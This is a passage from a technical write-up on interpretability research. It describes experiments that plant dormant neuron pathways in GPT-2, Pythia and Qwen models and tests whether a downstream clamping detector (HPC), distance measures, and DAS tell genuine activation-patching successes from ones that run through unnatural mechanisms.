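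Each planted unit reads the normalised input $\tilde x$ of an MLP a few layers after the patch, at the last token. It computes

$$a = \max(0,\ u^\top \tilde x - b),$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u^\top\tilde x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on every one of those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. A patch that pushes the later state past the threshold switches it on.

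Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half read high-variance activation directions, so a patch can trigger them by overshooting, and the rest read low-variance directions. The four families differ in where the units send their signal.

| Family | Destination of the signal |
|---|---|
| Silent | new neurons that write directly towards an answer or a random token |
| Hijack | one existing neuron with a large effect on the answer |
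| Distributed | 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each clipped to its natural range |

The first three families give individual neurons values they do not have on natural prompts. In the in-range family, only the combination of values is unnatural, as with the cancelling coordinates in Grant and colleagues' example.

Liu and Chen tested about 1.4 million interventions, including whole-state patches, differences of means at up to five times their normal strength, and several versions of DAS. They ran each one with the planted pathways on and off. If it produced the desired answer only when the pathways were on, they counted it as a success through the wrong mechanism.

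### A detector that looks downstream

Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), requires only natural prompts and access to the model. It first records the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end. Suppose a patch makes the model answer "she". The detector runs the patched model again, this time clamping each neuron to its natural range for "she", one layer after another. The score is the loss of support for the answer, relative to a typical natural margin:

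$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(L)\,(L - L_{\text{clamped}})\bigr)}{\text{median natural } |L|},$$

where $L$ is the logit difference after the patch. If $L$ is 5, clamping reduces it to 1 and the typical margin is 4, the score is 1.

A patch that moves the activation only within the null space of everything downstream scores zero, because no later neuron changes. Distance at the patched site cannot distinguish such a harmless patch from a harmful one. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each method's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful interventions. At those thresholds, the distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless null-space changes, while Grant and colleagues' procedure flagged 4% and HPC flagged none.

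Clamping neurons individually cannot reveal when values that are each natural form an unnatural combination. Liu and Chen therefore tested a variant that first projects each layer's activation onto a subspace fitted to the 30 natural activations nearest to it.

### Distance from natural activations is a poor guide

The next table shows the AUROC of four methods for separating misleading successes from genuine ones on the gender task, with misleading successes as the positive examples. AUROC is the same measure as a probe's AUC, and guessing scores 0.5. "Distance" is the distance from a subspace fitted to nearby natural activations at the patched site.

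| Model | Pathway | Distance | Grant and colleagues' procedure | HPC | HPC with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | distributed | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 Small | in-range | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | distributed | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | in-range | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | distributed | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
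| Pythia-6.9B | in-range | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | distributed | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | in-range | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Across all four families, this distance and the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task, so the misleading successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer when a planted pathway helps, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. On the agreement task, the distances also scored below chance in GPT-2 Small and Qwen, and near chance in the Pythia models.

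Reversing the rule, to distrust patches that stay close to natural activations, would work on some rows of the table, but the pattern depends on the mix of interventions, which included greatly amplified ones. When Liu and Chen scored all interventions instead of only the successful ones, larger distances were associated with greater reliance on the planted pathways, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.84. An unusually large distance can identify an extreme patch, but it doesn't show whether a successful patch used the right mechanism.

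A learned patch need not be extreme, either. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching along one direction never moves an activation by more than the natural difference between the two inputs.

HPC did much better on the silent, hijack and distributed families, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 1.00 across all models and both tasks. These pathways have the feature the detector is designed to detect, so Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check. In the silent family, the natural range of the new neurons is zero, so clamping them nearly repeats the operation that defines a misleading success.

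The in-range family is the harder test. Without projection, HPC scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projection raised these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but HPC remained at chance on Qwen's gender task. On GPT-2 Small, HPC was inconsistent even without projection, scoring 0.94 on agreement and 0.54 on gender.

Small differences between these figures mean little. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, misleading successes fell from 246 to 66 and HPC's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76. Across random seeds, however, HPC consistently outperformed distance on the three more visible families.

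### DAS finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. The table shows how many successes in the three more visible families got more than half of their margin from those pathways. The ranges are across families.

| Model | DAS success rate, gender | Successes mainly through planted pathways, gender | The same, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 87–91% | 90–95% | 0–7% |
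| Pythia-1.4B | 70–78% | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70–85% | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33–39% | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, DAS mostly ignored the mechanism the model normally uses. In GPT-2 Small, it succeeded on 68% of gender examples with in-range pathways, which it seldom used, and on about 90% with the more visible pathways. Selecting the direction with the higher accuracy would therefore have led a researcher to the misleading one.

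The planted pathways were strong, which helps explain why DAS selected them. Liu and Chen calibrated each unit so that exceeding its threshold by one natural standard deviation changed the logit difference by about 3, enough to multiply the odds by about 20. The experiment shows how DAS behaves when a model contains an easy shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often trained models contain one.

They then kept DAS from using the directions most likely to be genuine by requiring it to stay perpendicular to the 32 directions of greatest variance at the site and to the direction it had found in the unmodified model. DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples with the more visible pathways, and at least 76% of these successes came mainly through the pathways. On agreement in the Pythia models, only 20% to 51% of successes came mainly through the pathways, probably because the genuine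 signal extended beyond the excluded directions.

Liu and Chen tried to prevent false successes in GPT-2 Small by penalizing later MLP activations that deviated from the subspace occupied by natural runs with the desired answer. For ordinary DAS on the gender task, the penalty produced a much better direction with a small loss of accuracy. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the share of successes that came mainly through a visible pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%.

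With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, but 92% to 100% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty could steer DAS towards the genuine mechanism only when DAS was free to use that mechanism. These runs also don't show whether the penalty works against in-range pathways, because ordinary DAS did not rely on them even without the penalty.

### What happens in unmodified models?

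Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the original models and treated a success as suspicious if its score was above 1, meaning that clamping removes more than a typical natural margin. For whole-state patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. They included the indirect object task for three of the four models.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in one model. The table shows the results when it had to avoid only the direction of greatest variance and the ordinary DAS direction.

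| Model | Task | Average success rate | Suspicious successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | gender | 30.4% | 0 of 780 |
| Pythia-6.9B | agreement | 32.7% | 0 of 841 |
| Pythia-6.9B | indirect object | 23.8% | 0 of 611 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | gender | 2.8% | 10 of 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | agreement | 6.0% | 49 of 154 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | indirect object | 8.0% | 0 of 206 |

The Pythia results show that finding another effective direction is not enough to indicate a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen think the model's genuine signal probably occupies more than a few directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' view.

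In Qwen, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on agreement were suspicious, but it rarely succeeded on that task, so suspicious cases made up only about 2% of all attempts. All of them came from patches at the last token after layer 20, where ordinary DAS produced only 2 suspicious cases in 808 successes. The suspicious patches pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range instead of activating silent ones. They also moved the activation 2.5 to 7 times as far from its natural neighbours as whole-state patches did.

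Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows their true mechanism. Later layers may react to the clamping itself, which could exaggerate the answer's dependence on the clamped neurons. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same output. If clamping blocks one and another takes over, the score will be too low. The natural ranges come from the benchmark's own sentence templates, so a neuron outside its range on these prompts may behave normally on other text.

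### What the check would miss

Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to successes they knew were misleading, to learn how to interpret a low rate. The threshold flagged 80% to 94% of those that used the three more visible families. If natural hidden pathways resemble those families, a rate of at most 0.8% means that standard interventions hardly ever use such pathways in the tasks tested.

For in-range pathways, the threshold flagged at most 2.6% of misleading successes, and at most 0.3% in Pythia-6.9B. Even if every successful patch in an unmodified Pythia-6.9B relied on pathways like these, we would expect the check to flag no more than about 3 in 1,000. The zeros in the table therefore provide almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of neurons.

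The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, not attention. This matters for the 4,300 sites where Tanyel and Ayvaz found an effect of DAS but no significant positive effect of patching the whole state. At those sites, holding later attention weights fixed removed 75% of the combined DAS effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that such effects look like Grant and colleagues' pernicious divergences. Liu and Chen's low rates do not rule these effects out.

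The low rates also don't settle how common dormant pathways are. Makelov and colleagues expect a dormant pathway in the hidden layer of most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues already considered less prone to them. HPC might also have missed the MLP patch in GPT-2 Small, because the patch made the MLP write a signal that later heads normally read. If later neurons respond to this signal as they would to a natural one, each will stay within its range.

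The results weaken the broader worry that ordinary patches in the residual stream often succeed by driving single neurons to unnatural values. But Wu and colleagues would accept some unnatural routes as evidence of hidden causal structure. Liu and Chen also limit their objection to claims about the mechanism that a model uses on its own. A success through a hidden pathway still supports the narrower claim that a direction can control the output.
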